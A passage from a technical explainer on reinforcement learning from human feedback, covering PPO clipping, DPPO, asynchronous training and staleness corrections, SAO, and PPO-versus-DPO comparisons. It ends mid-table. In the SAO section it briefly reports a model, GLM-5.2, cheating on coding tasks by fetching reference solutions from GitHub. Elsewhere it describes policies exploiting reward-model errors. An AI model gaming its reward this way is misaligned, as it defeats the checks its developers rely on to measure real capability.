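- A summary without an end marker gets a fixed score of −1. The reward model learned to score text only at that marker, so its output elsewhere means nothing.
- The end marker must differ from the filler token that pads short texts. If they are the same, supervised training ignores both and the model may never learn to stop.

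Two of the four runs with 1-billion-parameter policies went wrong. Their KL divergence reached about 50 and 85, compared with 14 for OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter policy, and they produced summaries with the spaces between words missing. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, these summaries beat human-written ones less than 20% of the time, yet both runs had received higher rewards, even after the KL penalty. The optimizer had increased the reward as intended, so a weak reward model is the likelier cause. The difference between seeds still matters in practice, because a developer who trained only one policy could have got either result.

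Zheng and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ with 32 responses per update, while Huang and colleagues used 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 512. A larger batch usually tolerates a larger step because its gradient is less noisy, so copying a learning rate without its batch size is risky.

### Limiting probability instead of the ratio

PPO limits the relative change in each token's probability, so in a large vocabulary, likely tokens can move much further than rare ones in absolute terms. With ε = 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 loses its gradient once that probability reaches 0.012, a gain of 0.002. A token at 0.9 can fall to 0.72 before losing its gradient, a change 90 times as large. A token above 0.83 has no upper limit, because 1.2 times its probability is more than 1.

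Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this slows learning about rare tokens and allows dangerous changes to common ones. When they trained models on mathematics, most clipped tokens had a probability below 0.15. Many were numbers or words such as "Wait" and "Since", which often mark a step in the reasoning. Removing the limit for tokens below 0.1 made a 1.7-billion-parameter model learn considerably faster.

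Their replacement is divergence proximal policy optimization (DPPO). It drops a token from the update if both of these conditions hold:

1. The token has already moved in the direction its advantage favours (Â > 0 and ρ > 1, or Â < 0 and ρ < 1).
2. D > δ, where D measures the change in the policy at that position and δ is a fixed threshold.

The simplest choice is D = |π_old(a_t|s_t) − π_θ(a_t|s_t)|, the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. This is a lower bound on the total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes over the whole vocabulary. A second choice is the KL divergence between the old and new policies, computed as if there were only two outcomes, the sampled token and any other token. The table below shows the range in which a token keeps its gradient in both directions.

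| Starting probability | PPO, ε = 0.2 | DPPO, absolute change, δ = 0.2 | DPPO, KL, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.008–0.012 | 0–0.21 | 0.00002–0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.35–0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.72–1 | 0.70–1 | 0.78–0.97 |
| 0.99 | 0.79–1 | 0.79–1 | 0.92–1 |

With these settings, the absolute-change version is never stricter than PPO, even for common tokens. Only the KL version is stricter for common tokens. Both versions did well in the experiments, so the benefit probably comes mainly from looser limits on rare tokens.

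Some limit is still necessary. On the small set of solvable mathematics problems described earlier, methods with no limit collapsed despite very low learning rates. Qi and colleagues then changed one of these methods to block updates that would further lower a token's probability if it had already fallen by at least 0.5. This prevented the collapse, although it blocked at most 0.5% of updates. When they loosened the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again. PPO's clipping would also block the updates blocked at 0.5, because a token whose probability has fallen by that much must have a ratio of 0.5 or less. The experiment is therefore good evidence for having a limit, but not for preferring DPPO's limit to PPO's.

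The better evidence for DPPO comes from direct comparisons. In five mathematics set-ups with 8- and 30-billion-parameter models, it learned faster and reached higher final scores than GRPO with ratio clipping, which collapsed in one set-up. DPPO was also less sensitive to its settings, with similar results for thresholds from 0.10 to 0.20 on the absolute change, while GRPO's results varied more with its upper limit. In later value-model tests by Qi and colleagues, which used four updates per batch, DPPO's rule also kept PPO from collapsing.

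Qi and colleagues also tested DPPO with a learned reward model. They compared DPPO with GRPO after 150 steps of training a 4-billion-parameter chat model, using AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark in which a language model judges the responses.

| Model | Reward-model score | Win rate | Win rate adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 69.4% | 59.4% |
| GRPO | 36.7 | 72.2% | 77.1% |
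| DPPO | 51.3 | 79.9% | 80.9% |

By step 450, DPPO's reward had risen to 70.3, but later checkpoints did worse on AlpacaEval. With faster optimization, the policy starts exploiting the reward model's errors sooner. The comparison with GRPO is at equal training steps, so it doesn't show whether DPPO gives better responses at the same reward. Neither method used a value model in this comparison.

DPPO's theoretical support is weaker than its results. Qi and colleagues prove that

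true improvement ≥ estimated improvement − 4ξD̄

where ξ is the largest possible absolute reward and D̄ is the expected total variation summed over a response. If the total variation averages just 0.001 per token, a 2,000-token response has a penalty of 8ξ. The average reward can never change by more than 2ξ, so the bound guarantees nothing at that length. The best form of limit is also unsettled. *BandPO* (2026) keeps clipping but calculates a separate interval for each token probability, and *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) questions DPPO's use of the same threshold at every position in a response.

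### Whether PPO is comparatively stable

PPO's relative stability depends on the method it is compared with. *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* (Sun, 2023) attributes PPO's stability to nearly on-policy data and cautious updates, but it compares PPO with methods that learn action values from old data. RLHF developers rarely consider those methods, and their usual alternatives are a policy gradient without clipping, a group baseline and DPO.

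PPO is more stable than an unclipped policy gradient when training is long and each batch is used for several updates, as the robot and mathematics results both suggest. But clipping made little difference in Ahmadian and colleagues' experiments, which used short responses and learned rewards. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) attributes PPO's success to a strong gradient signal and other stabilizing techniques rather than to strict enforcement of a limit.

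PPO is not generally more stable than methods without a value model, such as GRPO and RLOO. GRPO normally uses the same clipping, and RLOO can too. A bad value model can also cause the collapse that clipping is meant to prevent in PPO.

DPO is easier to keep stable than PPO because its data never changes, so a bad update can't lead to bad samples. It also has no value model or generation program to go wrong. DPO still has problems, but they can be consistent across runs. When Huang and colleagues used DPO models to predict labelers' choices, the models were less accurate than ordinary reward models at all three sizes and with all four seeds. This test measured how well DPO models judge summaries, which may differ from how well they write them. A team that chooses PPO over DPO therefore needs to expect better responses, because training will not be easier.

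### Starting settings and warning signs

The following settings are a reasonable start for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Setting | Starting value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per batch | 512 | Huang and colleagues; InstructGPT |
| Updates per batch | 4 | Huang and colleagues; Qi and colleagues |
| Clipping range ε | 0.2 | Schulman and colleagues; Huang and colleagues |
| Policy learning rate | 10⁻⁶; up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ with 512 responses per update, 5 × 10⁻⁷ with 32 | Qi and colleagues; Huang and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues |
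| Value-model learning rate | 3 to 10 times the policy's | Zheng and colleagues; Qi and colleagues |
| KL coefficient β | 0.05 | Huang and colleagues; Zheng and colleagues |
| Dropout | Off | Huang and colleagues |
| Alternative for long responses | DPPO with δ = 0.15 to 0.2 on the absolute change | Qi and colleagues |

If a run goes wrong, lowering the learning rate or making fewer passes over each batch is usually a better first response than lowering ε. A lower learning rate makes every update smaller, and fewer passes mean fewer updates in which the policy can move away from the policy that generated the data. Lowering ε has no effect on the first update of each batch and can further slow learning about rare tokens.

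| Warning sign | Likely cause | First thing to try |
|---|---|---|
| Ratios differ from 1 before the first update | Dropout, or a numerical mismatch between the generation and training programs | Turn dropout off and compare the two sets of log-probabilities |
| The share of clipped tokens keeps rising | Too much movement within each batch | Use fewer passes or a lower learning rate |
| KL divergence or gradient norm jumps within a few updates | An update that was too large | Return to an earlier checkpoint and halve the learning rate |
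| Reward collapses after a steady rise | Updates that are too large, or a bad value model | Check the value model on fresh continuations before changing the policy's settings |
| Reward rises while responses get longer and perplexity falls | Errors in the reward model | Read samples and have an independent judge compare them |
| Seeds end with very different KL divergences | Fragile settings or a weak reward model | Compare samples from the best and worst seeds |

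## Sampling and training at the same time

PPO usually makes several updates from each batch, so it already tolerates samples that are a few updates old. Asynchronous training uses that tolerance to save time. One group of GPUs generates responses while another trains on finished ones, so training doesn't have to wait for the longest response in the current batch.

### Three timelines

Suppose one group of GPUs takes 10 minutes to generate a batch, because the longest response takes that long. It would need only 6 minutes per batch if it could start a new response whenever another finished. A second group takes 6 minutes to score the batch and make one update. (The numbers are invented.)

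In synchronous training, each group is idle while the other works. The first group generates a batch from minute 0 to minute 10, and the second trains on it from minute 10 to minute 16. The first group then starts generating the next batch with the new weights.

In one-step-behind training, the generator starts its second batch at minute 10 with the old weights, while the trainer works on the first batch. At minute 20, the trainer starts on the second batch, and the generator receives the weights from the first update. From then on, every batch comes from a policy one update older than the one being trained.

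The third arrangement also updates the weights in the middle of a response. Each finished response goes into a queue, and the generator immediately starts on another prompt. The trainer trains on a batch as soon as the queue holds enough responses, then sends the new weights to the generator. The generator pauses, loads them and continues each unfinished response from where it stopped. If the weights are updated every 6 minutes, a response that takes 10 minutes to generate will contain text from two or three versions of the policy.

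| Arrangement | Time per step | Trainer idle | Staleness of the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 16 minutes | 63% | None |
| One step behind | 10 minutes | 40% | One update |
| Updates in mid-response | 6 minutes | Almost never | Varies within a response |

A synchronous run could instead use all the GPUs for each stage in turn, which would narrow the gap. But adding GPUs speeds up generation of a fixed batch only modestly, as the coding-agent measurements in the section on cost showed. Training one step behind can at most halve the time per step, and does so only if generation and training take equally long.

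### Speed and quality with learned rewards

The main evidence on preference training comes from *Asynchronous RLHF* (Noukhovitch, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama chatbot on answers generated one step earlier and compared it with a synchronous run. GPT-4o preferred each model's answers to human-written ones 57.2% of the time, and the asynchronous run took 38% less time. In a test on school mathematics with a verifiable reward, asynchronous training cut the time from 218 to 129 minutes with no loss of accuracy. That is 41% less time, which the paper reports as 68% faster because it compares speeds.

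The chatbot's synchronous run left its generation GPU idle during training and its seven training GPUs idle during generation. Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that well-optimized synchronous libraries would probably beat their set-up. These runs also used online DPO, not PPO. Online DPO samples two responses to each prompt, uses the reward model to pick the better one and applies the DPO loss to the pair.

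They chose online DPO because stale samples hurt PPO more. In a separate test, 410-million-parameter policies learned to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model standing in for human judges. The policy generated enough responses for N updates at a time, so a larger N meant older samples. PPO was the best method at N = 1 and nearly as good at N = 2, but got much worse as N rose. At N = 64, only online DPO still learned a reasonable amount. With online DPO, stale samples hurt larger policies less, but the size of the reward model made no difference.

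Stale samples didn't change PPO's trade-off between win rate and KL divergence. All its runs lay on about the same curve, but those with older samples had not moved as far along it. A PPO run on stale data may therefore need more updates to reach the same quality, which offsets some of the time it saves.

Idle GPUs can also do extra work. When generation was the slower stage, training two or three times on each batch raised the win rate for the same number of samples. When training was slower, sampling four responses per prompt and using only the best and worst made the asynchronous run 2.5 times as fast as the synchronous one. Both changes had the drawback of increasing KL divergence.

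### Newer systems

Later papers report larger savings. *Trajectory Balance with Asynchrony* (2025) reports speedups of at least four times on tasks that include preference tuning, but it replaces PPO's objective with one designed for old samples. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports matching the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105, using samples two steps old and an adjustment described below. Its benchmarks were mathematics, reasoning and tool use.

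Asynchrony removes the wait for the longest response, but the trainer still has to wait if the generator is slower on average. Chen, Cheang and Patel (2026), in *RL Systems Mind the Gap*, measured several asynchronous runs that trained large models as coding agents. In one, the trainer could process 2.75 samples a second but the generator delivered only 1.95, even with three times as many GPUs, so the trainer waited 30% of the time. That run also started more rollouts than it needed and threw away 60% of them, mostly because they were unfinished when the batch filled up. Discarding unfinished rollouts favours short responses, so it can change what the policy learns as well as how fast it learns.

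In another run, the trainer waited 74% of the time because the tasks were too easy. The model solved 55% of the problems in all 16 attempts, and those problems provide no signal when training uses a group baseline. Harder problems would help more than extra GPUs.

### Measuring staleness

A response written by several versions of the policy has no single age. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) therefore averages over its tokens. If version v_t wrote token t, the current version was c when the response finished, and the trainer uses it at version j, then for a response of T tokens

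staleness = (1/T) Σ_t (c − v_t) + (j − c)

Part of a response's staleness builds up during generation and the rest in the queue. Suppose version 10 generated 60% of a response, version 11 generated the rest, and the trainer uses it at version 13. Its staleness is 0.6 + 2 = 2.6 versions. Faster generation would reduce only the 0.6. The 2 comes from waiting in the queue, so reducing it would take a shorter queue.

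Unlike in ordinary chat, an agent's task can also become stale. A coding agent that resumes after a weight update has to work with files that an earlier version left half edited. Chen and colleagues suspect that this contributed to a low success rate in one of their runs.

### Two programs, two probabilities

Even with no delay, the samples are not exactly on-policy. Lambert's online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (the RLHF Book), explains that the inference engine and the training program use different low-level code, numerical precision and ways of splitting the model across GPUs, so they can give the same token slightly different probabilities even when their weights are identical.

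In principle, importance sampling corrects both this mismatch and staleness. It weights each sample by its probability under the policy in training, divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. The documentation of verl, an open-source training library, gives the weight for a whole response as a product with one ratio per token:

w = ρ_1 × ρ_2 × … × ρ_T

If the trainer gives each of 1,000 tokens a probability 1% higher than the engine did, the response's weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. If each probability is 1% lower, the weight is about 0.00004, and the response has almost no effect on the update. Gaps of 1% in random directions mostly cancel, typically changing the weight by a factor of only about 1.4. Staleness is riskier for the weight than random rounding error, because an update that reinforces a response can raise the probability of many of its tokens together.

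One large weight can take over a batch. A common measure of this is the effective sample size:

ESS = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

The effective sample size of 512 responses with equal weights is 512. If one response has a weight of 21,000 and the others have a weight of 1, it is about 1.05, so the gradient effectively comes from one response. The *Stable Asynchrony* paper finds that a falling effective sample size reliably predicts noisier gradients, and its method lowers the learning rate when the effective sample size falls. Capping the whole-response weight was not enough in the paper's experiments: the gradient norm jumped, and training then collapsed.

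### Corrections for each token

Most systems correct each token separately. *Truncated importance sampling* multiplies a token's gradient by min(ρ_t, C), so no token's weight exceeds C. Open Instruct, an open-source training library, uses C = 2. The method introduces some bias, because it caps large weights and ignores that the earlier tokens also came from a different policy, but it limits the noise however long the response is.

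A developer can fit this ratio into PPO in two ways. The first is to run the finished responses through the trainer before the first update and use the trainer's probabilities as π_old in PPO's ratio. A separate truncated weight then corrects the difference between trainer and engine. The second is to use the engine's recorded probabilities as π_old, which saves a forward pass. PPO's ratio then accounts for the numerical mismatch as well as the change in the policy. John Schulman, the lead author of the original PPO paper, remarked in June 2026 that PPO's ratio had turned out to correct such errors. The disadvantage of the second option is that the ratio no longer starts at 1, so clipping can affect tokens before the policy has changed.

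Recorded probabilities also help when the weights change mid-response, because without them the trainer would need to keep every version of the weights that generated part of the response to recompute π_old. Tong, Li and Sheng (2026) argue in *Justifying Importance Sampling with Sliding Latest Policy Trajectories* that importance sampling remains valid for such responses, since the versions can be treated as a single policy that changes along the way.

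A third correction, *score centering*, removes a bias that comes from the average advantage. The proof that a baseline leaves the gradient unchanged relied on ∇log π averaging to zero over tokens sampled from the same policy. If the engine samples from a slightly different distribution, the average is no longer zero. In the earlier two-token example, the trainer gave A and B a probability of 0.5 each, and ∇log π was +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. If the engine samples A with a probability of 0.52, the average is 0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02. A positive average advantage then pushes the policy towards A even if A is no better than B.

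Score centering subtracts this average at every position. Calculating the average exactly requires the engine's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, so in practice the engine records probabilities for only its most likely tokens and the trainer approximates the rest. According to the RLHF Book, many leading laboratories quietly use the method.

### SAO

PPO's clipping doesn't apply when a token has a negative advantage and its ratio has risen. The size of the gradient is then proportional to the ratio, so if the engine gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer now gives it 0.05, the token counts 50 times as much as it would on-policy. This problem matters more as samples get older.

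Single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO), from Hou and colleagues, closes this gap by dropping every token whose ratio ρ_t is outside a fixed band, whatever the sign of its advantage Â_t. The ratio is the current policy's probability for the token divided by the probability the engine recorded. Each token inside the band contributes the gradient ρ_t Â_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t).

| Method | Range of ratios | Tokens outside it |
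|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.8 to 1.2 | Lose their gradient only if the advantage favours moving further out |
| Truncated importance sampling | Up to 2 | Count as if the ratio were 2 |
| SAO, mathematics | 0.7 to 6 | Dropped |
| SAO, coding | 0.2 to 4 | Dropped |

SAO also samples only one response per prompt. With a group baseline, the first responses to finish get staler while they wait for the slowest one in their group. A single response can go to the trainer immediately, but it needs a value model for its baseline. SAO updates the value model twice for every policy update so that its predictions keep up with the policy. It also freezes the value model's attention layers, which had produced very large gradients. In agent tasks, the advantage calculation skips text that the model read but did not write, such as command output, and links the end of each action to the start of the next.

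Hou and colleagues tested SAO on a 30-billion-parameter model, with 128 responses per batch. The GRPO batches also had 128 responses, divided into 16 groups of eight. The scores are percentages.

| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO with ordinary clipping | 84.2 | 54.8 | – |
| GRPO with SAO's masking | 93.5 | 70.8 | 27.0 |
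| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 29.8 |

GRPO with ordinary clipping collapsed near step 160, so its scores are the last ones before the collapse. SAO trained stably for about 1,000 steps. GRPO with SAO's masking was also stable, and it performed about as well as SAO until step 400. Most of the improvement in mathematics therefore came from masking, while the value model and single responses added about 4 points. On SWE-Bench Verified, the 2.8-point lead amounts to 14 of 500 problems. This is weaker evidence than the mathematics scores because those are averaged over 4 to 16 evaluation runs.

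The value model's training also affected the scores. Updating the value model once per policy step instead of twice lowered the scores to 95.0 on AIME and 69.8 on BeyondAIME. Training the attention layers lowered the AIME score to 90.6 but hardly changed the BeyondAIME score. Replacing the value model with the average of a prompt's last eight rewards lowered the scores to 79.8 and 55.3.

*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai switched from GRPO to SAO to train GLM-5.2 because it had to divide long attempts into pieces, which made them hard to average within a group. Training became more stable, but the reward didn't become more reliable. GLM-5.2 cheated more often than its predecessor, for instance by fetching reference solutions from GitHub, so Z.ai added a filter to block this.

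Hou and colleagues warn that their results may not transfer to RLHF outside agent tasks. Their closest test was a simulated writing task. A language model judged the quality and style of each response, and the preferred style changed during training. SAO adapted faster than a baseline that averaged the last 128 rewards. This result shows the benefit of a value model when preferences change, but they did not compare SAO with GRPO on this task.

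### A reproduction without the pretrained value model

SAO depends on extensive pretraining of its value model, which Z.ai has not released. *Li2SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the method in October with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a value model that started from the policy's weights and had only ten warm-up steps. GRPO ran on the same asynchronous system, which discarded samples above a staleness limit. The scores are average percentage accuracy on three years of AIME problems.

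| Method after 500 steps | Mathematics in a single response | Mathematics with a Python tool |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 63.6 | 61.8 |
| SAO without value pretraining | 61.9 | 63.2 |
| SAO with a group baseline at first | 67.0 | 64.6 |

GRPO scored higher than PPO on single-response reasoning and lower on the agent task, but the differences are under two points and each comes from one small model. The gap was much larger early in training, when GRPO led by 11.1 points in single-response mathematics after 200 steps. When policy training began, the value model's explained variance was about −3 on that task and −5 on the tool task, far worse than predicting a constant.

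Bai and colleagues fixed this by starting with a group baseline of eight responses per prompt. They trained the value model alongside the policy and switched to one response per prompt once the value model could distinguish good responses from bad ones. This version performed best on both tasks, so a team without a pretrained value model can start this way instead of running a separate pretraining stage.

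GRPO also trained for all 500 steps here without the collapse that Hou and colleagues saw. Asynchronous GRPO can therefore be stable in some setups, and the limit on staleness may be one reason.

### Choosing a staleness limit

A limit counted in updates has to be chosen together with the learning rate, which determines how far the policy moves in each update. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, varied both on Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters, using verifiable mathematics rewards and no correction for staleness beyond ordinary clipping. The table shows how many updates each run made before it collapsed.

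| Updates between weight transfers | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when the interval times the learning rate was at most 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. Doubling the interval therefore requires halving the learning rate to keep the product the same. Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate, so halving the rate may only delay the collapse. The pattern is less exact than it looks, because Song and colleagues recorded collapse only at weight transfers.

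The numerical threshold doesn't carry over to other set-ups. The reproduction of OpenAI's summarization work used four updates per batch at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, a product of 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, and its largest policy still trained well. A team has to find its own threshold with a few short runs and then test the chosen setting for the full planned length.

For preference training with PPO, a staleness limit of one step is a sensible start, since the evidence with learned rewards supports little more. If the trainer still waits for samples, the queue is the next thing to check. If it is empty, generation is too slow, and a higher staleness limit won't help. The two runs by Chen and colleagues described above allowed 16 steps of staleness, and their trainers still spent much of the time waiting. A talk at AI Engineer Code 2025 recommends fixing the acceptable staleness and the number of GPUs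 first, then finding the split between generation and training that gives the highest throughput.

The software's staleness setting may also not be a strict limit. In *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?*, a threshold of eight restricts the amount of unfinished and waiting work, but individual responses can be older than that. To enforce a strict limit, the trainer must check each sample's age and discard those that are too old.

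A run should log the following:

- The average and maximum staleness, split into generation and queueing. A growing queue means that the generator is too fast for the trainer, and some of its GPUs should move to training.
- The ratio between trainer and engine probabilities before the first update, for samples that the current weights generated. Any gap there is numerical mismatch, and a sudden increase often points to a software change or a failed weight transfer.
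- The share of tokens that the correction caps or drops, and the effective sample size. A low share is not proof of safety. In the tests by Hou and colleagues, a PPO variant without masking clipped almost no tokens and collapsed after about 90 steps.
- The time the trainer spends waiting, and the share and length of discarded responses.
- Reward and accuracy on a fixed set of prompts after each weight transfer. Song and colleagues also tracked how closely successive gradients pointed in the same direction, but near the stability threshold this rose only shortly before the collapse. Frequent checkpoints are more useful than relying on that warning.

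## Checking what fresh sampling gains over a fixed set of comparisons

PPO can use samples that are a few updates old, but DPO trains on comparisons that may predate the run. DPO also takes much less compute, so the case for PPO depends on what fresh samples add. Supporters of PPO often say that it explores well, which in practice means that the policy generates responses that are not in the comparisons, the reward model scores them, and the next update corrects the policy's current mistakes.

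Suppose that, halfway through a run, the summarization policy starts adding cheerful endings that the post doesn't support. The supervised model never wrote such endings, so labelers never compared them, and a fixed set of comparisons contains nothing that would correct them. PPO samples them, and if the reward model gives them low scores, the updates make them rarer.

PPO explores only by sampling from its own policy, though. A response with a probability of one in a million appears on average once in a million samples for the same prompt, and the whole InstructGPT run had 256,000 responses across all its prompts. The policy can only reach such a response in steps. Suppose the response depends on 20 word choices, each with a probability of one half, so its probability is about one in a million. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses with more of the right choices, training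 might raise each probability to 0.8, and the complete response would then appear about once in 87 samples. With a pass-or-fail reward, the policy would almost never sample a passing response to learn from.

### DPO's loss and the responses nobody compared

DPO starts from the same KL-penalized objective as PPO. The policy that maximizes it has a known form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x)

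where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Putting the remaining term in place of the reward model's score gives the DPO loss:

loss = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x) ) ) ]

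This loss falls when the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. It doesn't determine where the rest of the probability goes. In this invented example, a prompt has three possible responses and labelers compared only two of them:

| | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred response | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Rejected response | 0.45 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
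| Response nobody compared | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| KL divergence from the reference model | 0 | 0.34 | 1.38 |

Both policies make the preferred response ten times as likely as the rejected one, so they have the same DPO loss. PPO's objective differs between them because Policy B has four times the KL penalty and generates the third response so often that the reward model would score it many times.

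Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, compared DPO with PPO using small networks, eight prompts and eight possible responses. DPO raised the probability of one response outside the comparisons from 0.11 to 0.23. The reward model also overrated some responses outside the comparisons, but PPO's KL penalty kept their probabilities low.

They also prove that DPO's loss allows every solution that PPO can reach, plus some that PPO can't. The proof that DPO allows extra solutions relies on a reference model that gives some response a probability of exactly zero, which a language model doesn't do. If every response has a nonzero probability, any policy that minimizes DPO's loss is also the best policy under some reward model that fits the comparisons equally well. PPO's protection therefore depends on whether its trained reward model scores unfamiliar responses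 sensibly.

### PPO against DPO in 2024

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods, including iterative DPO, on larger models. Iterative DPO samples new responses after each round, labels them with a reward model or a test program, and trains again. The dialogue and safety results come from 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models with learned rewards, and the coding results come from a 34-billion-parameter model with verifiable rewards.

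| Measure | Supervised model | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue: score from a reward model not used in training | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| Safety: share of safe responses | 52.1% | 95.8% | 99.9% | 99.5% |
| Safety: helpfulness relative to a published model | −2.12 | −2.86 | −2.96 | 1.69 |
| Introductory APPS coding problems solved in five tries | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
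| CodeContests problems solved | 15.2% | 0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

In dialogue, with GPT-4 as the judge, PPO's responses beat DPO's in 42% of cases and lost in 30%. They beat iterative DPO's in 36% and lost in 28%, so new samples closed part of the gap.

The coding results are less decisive than they look. The DPO model on CodeContests wrote meaningless code, which suggests a failed run more than a typical result. PPO also needed careful tuning. A basic version with batches of 64 solved only 18.0% of the introductory problems, less than half the supervised model's share, before Xu and colleagues normalized the advantages, enlarged the batches and let the reference model slowly follow the policy. DPO's results also depended on its training data. On the safety task, 55.4% of its responses were safe when the starting model had never trained on that kind of text, and 71.8% were safe when the starting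 model had first had supervised training on safe responses from the same dataset.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found a much smaller difference. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter model separately with DPO and PPO on each of five preference datasets, then tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks. DPO trained on the same comparisons as PPO's reward model. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average. It led by 2.9 points in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but trailed by 2.5 in truthfulness.

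PPO's lead on safety comes from a single dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, the two methods scored within a point of each other. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method. With DPO alone, the average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across the 14 datasets that Ivison and colleagues tried.

### Fresh samples, the reward model or the loss

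PPO differs from DPO in its samples, its separate reward model and its loss, so these comparisons can't show which difference produces the gain. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) kept the loss the same by using IPO for both online and offline training. IPO is related to DPO and pushes the difference between the two log ratios towards a fixed target. The online version trained on pairs of responses that the current policy had just generated, and the offline version trained on a fixed dataset. An 11-billion-parameter preference model replaced human judges, and most policies had 770 million parameters.

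At the same KL divergence, online training generally gave better responses than offline training, and its best result was higher on all four tasks. The lead was large for summarization and helpfulness and small for harmlessness and Chatbot Arena prompts. Tang and colleagues tried several settings for offline training and only one for online training, which makes the online lead more convincing.

They then saved every pair from an online run, with its labels, shuffled the pairs and trained an offline policy on them. On most tasks this policy did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it had the same data as the online policy in a different order. A little shuffling did no harm, which is consistent with the tolerance for stale samples in asynchronous training. Offline training worked poorly on responses from a finished, high-quality policy and better on pairs in which at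 least one response came from the supervised model. The responses' similarity to the policy's current output therefore seems to matter more than their quality or variety.

The loss affects how much this timing matters. When Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with ordinary fine-tuning on the better response of each pair, the shuffled data worked about as well as online training. The gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly as policies got larger. Offline training also lowered the probability of the preferred responses more than online training did, so that probability moved to other text, as in the example of policy B.

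Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, repeated the comparison with a newer model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For chat, they trained every version against the same learned reward model and varied only how often the program that generates responses received new weights. They also ran GRPO for comparison, but not PPO. Language models judged the responses on the two chat benchmarks, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. The mathematics runs used a verifiable reward.

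| Method | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | Math500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| Offline DPO | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, new weights every 100 updates | – | – | 58.9 |
| DPO, new weights every 10 updates | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, new weights every 5 updates | 78.7 | 49.8 | – |
| DPO, new weights every update | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

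Offline DPO also used the reward model's labels, but only on responses from the starting model. The large gap between it and the other rows is therefore good evidence that fresh samples help. The choice of loss function mattered much less, since online DPO and GRPO each scored highest on one of the chat benchmarks. Chat responses grew longer in the online runs as the policy exploited the reward model's bias toward longer responses. Lanchantin and colleagues limited this effect by using a length-adjusted score to choose checkpoints.

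Other studies have mostly found the same. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) cites five papers in which repeated sampling beat purely offline training. *CroCo* (2026), which trains models across languages, is an exception. Its offline DPO run rose to about 0.6 points above the baseline and stayed there, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the baseline. The paper attributes this to online training exploiting the errors of an external reward model.

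Fresh samples contain no new information about what people want, because no person judges them. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that training a policy directly on the comparisons gives the same result as training a reward model and then using reinforcement learning, under ideal conditions and when the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of preferences. Where reinforcement learning does better in practice, they favour the explanation that judging a response is often easier than writing one. On this account, the reward model learns more from the comparisons than a policy trained directly on them would, and reinforcement learning then finds a policy that the reward model scores highly.

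This is compatible with the evidence for fresh samples. The reward model contains the information about preferences, and sampling applies it to the policy's current responses. Without fresh samples, the policy learns only from the reward model's scores for old responses. If the reward model is poor, the policy mainly learns the reward model's errors from fresh samples.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out when each method should win, given unlimited data and perfect training:

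| | Reward model can represent the true preferences | Reward model can't |
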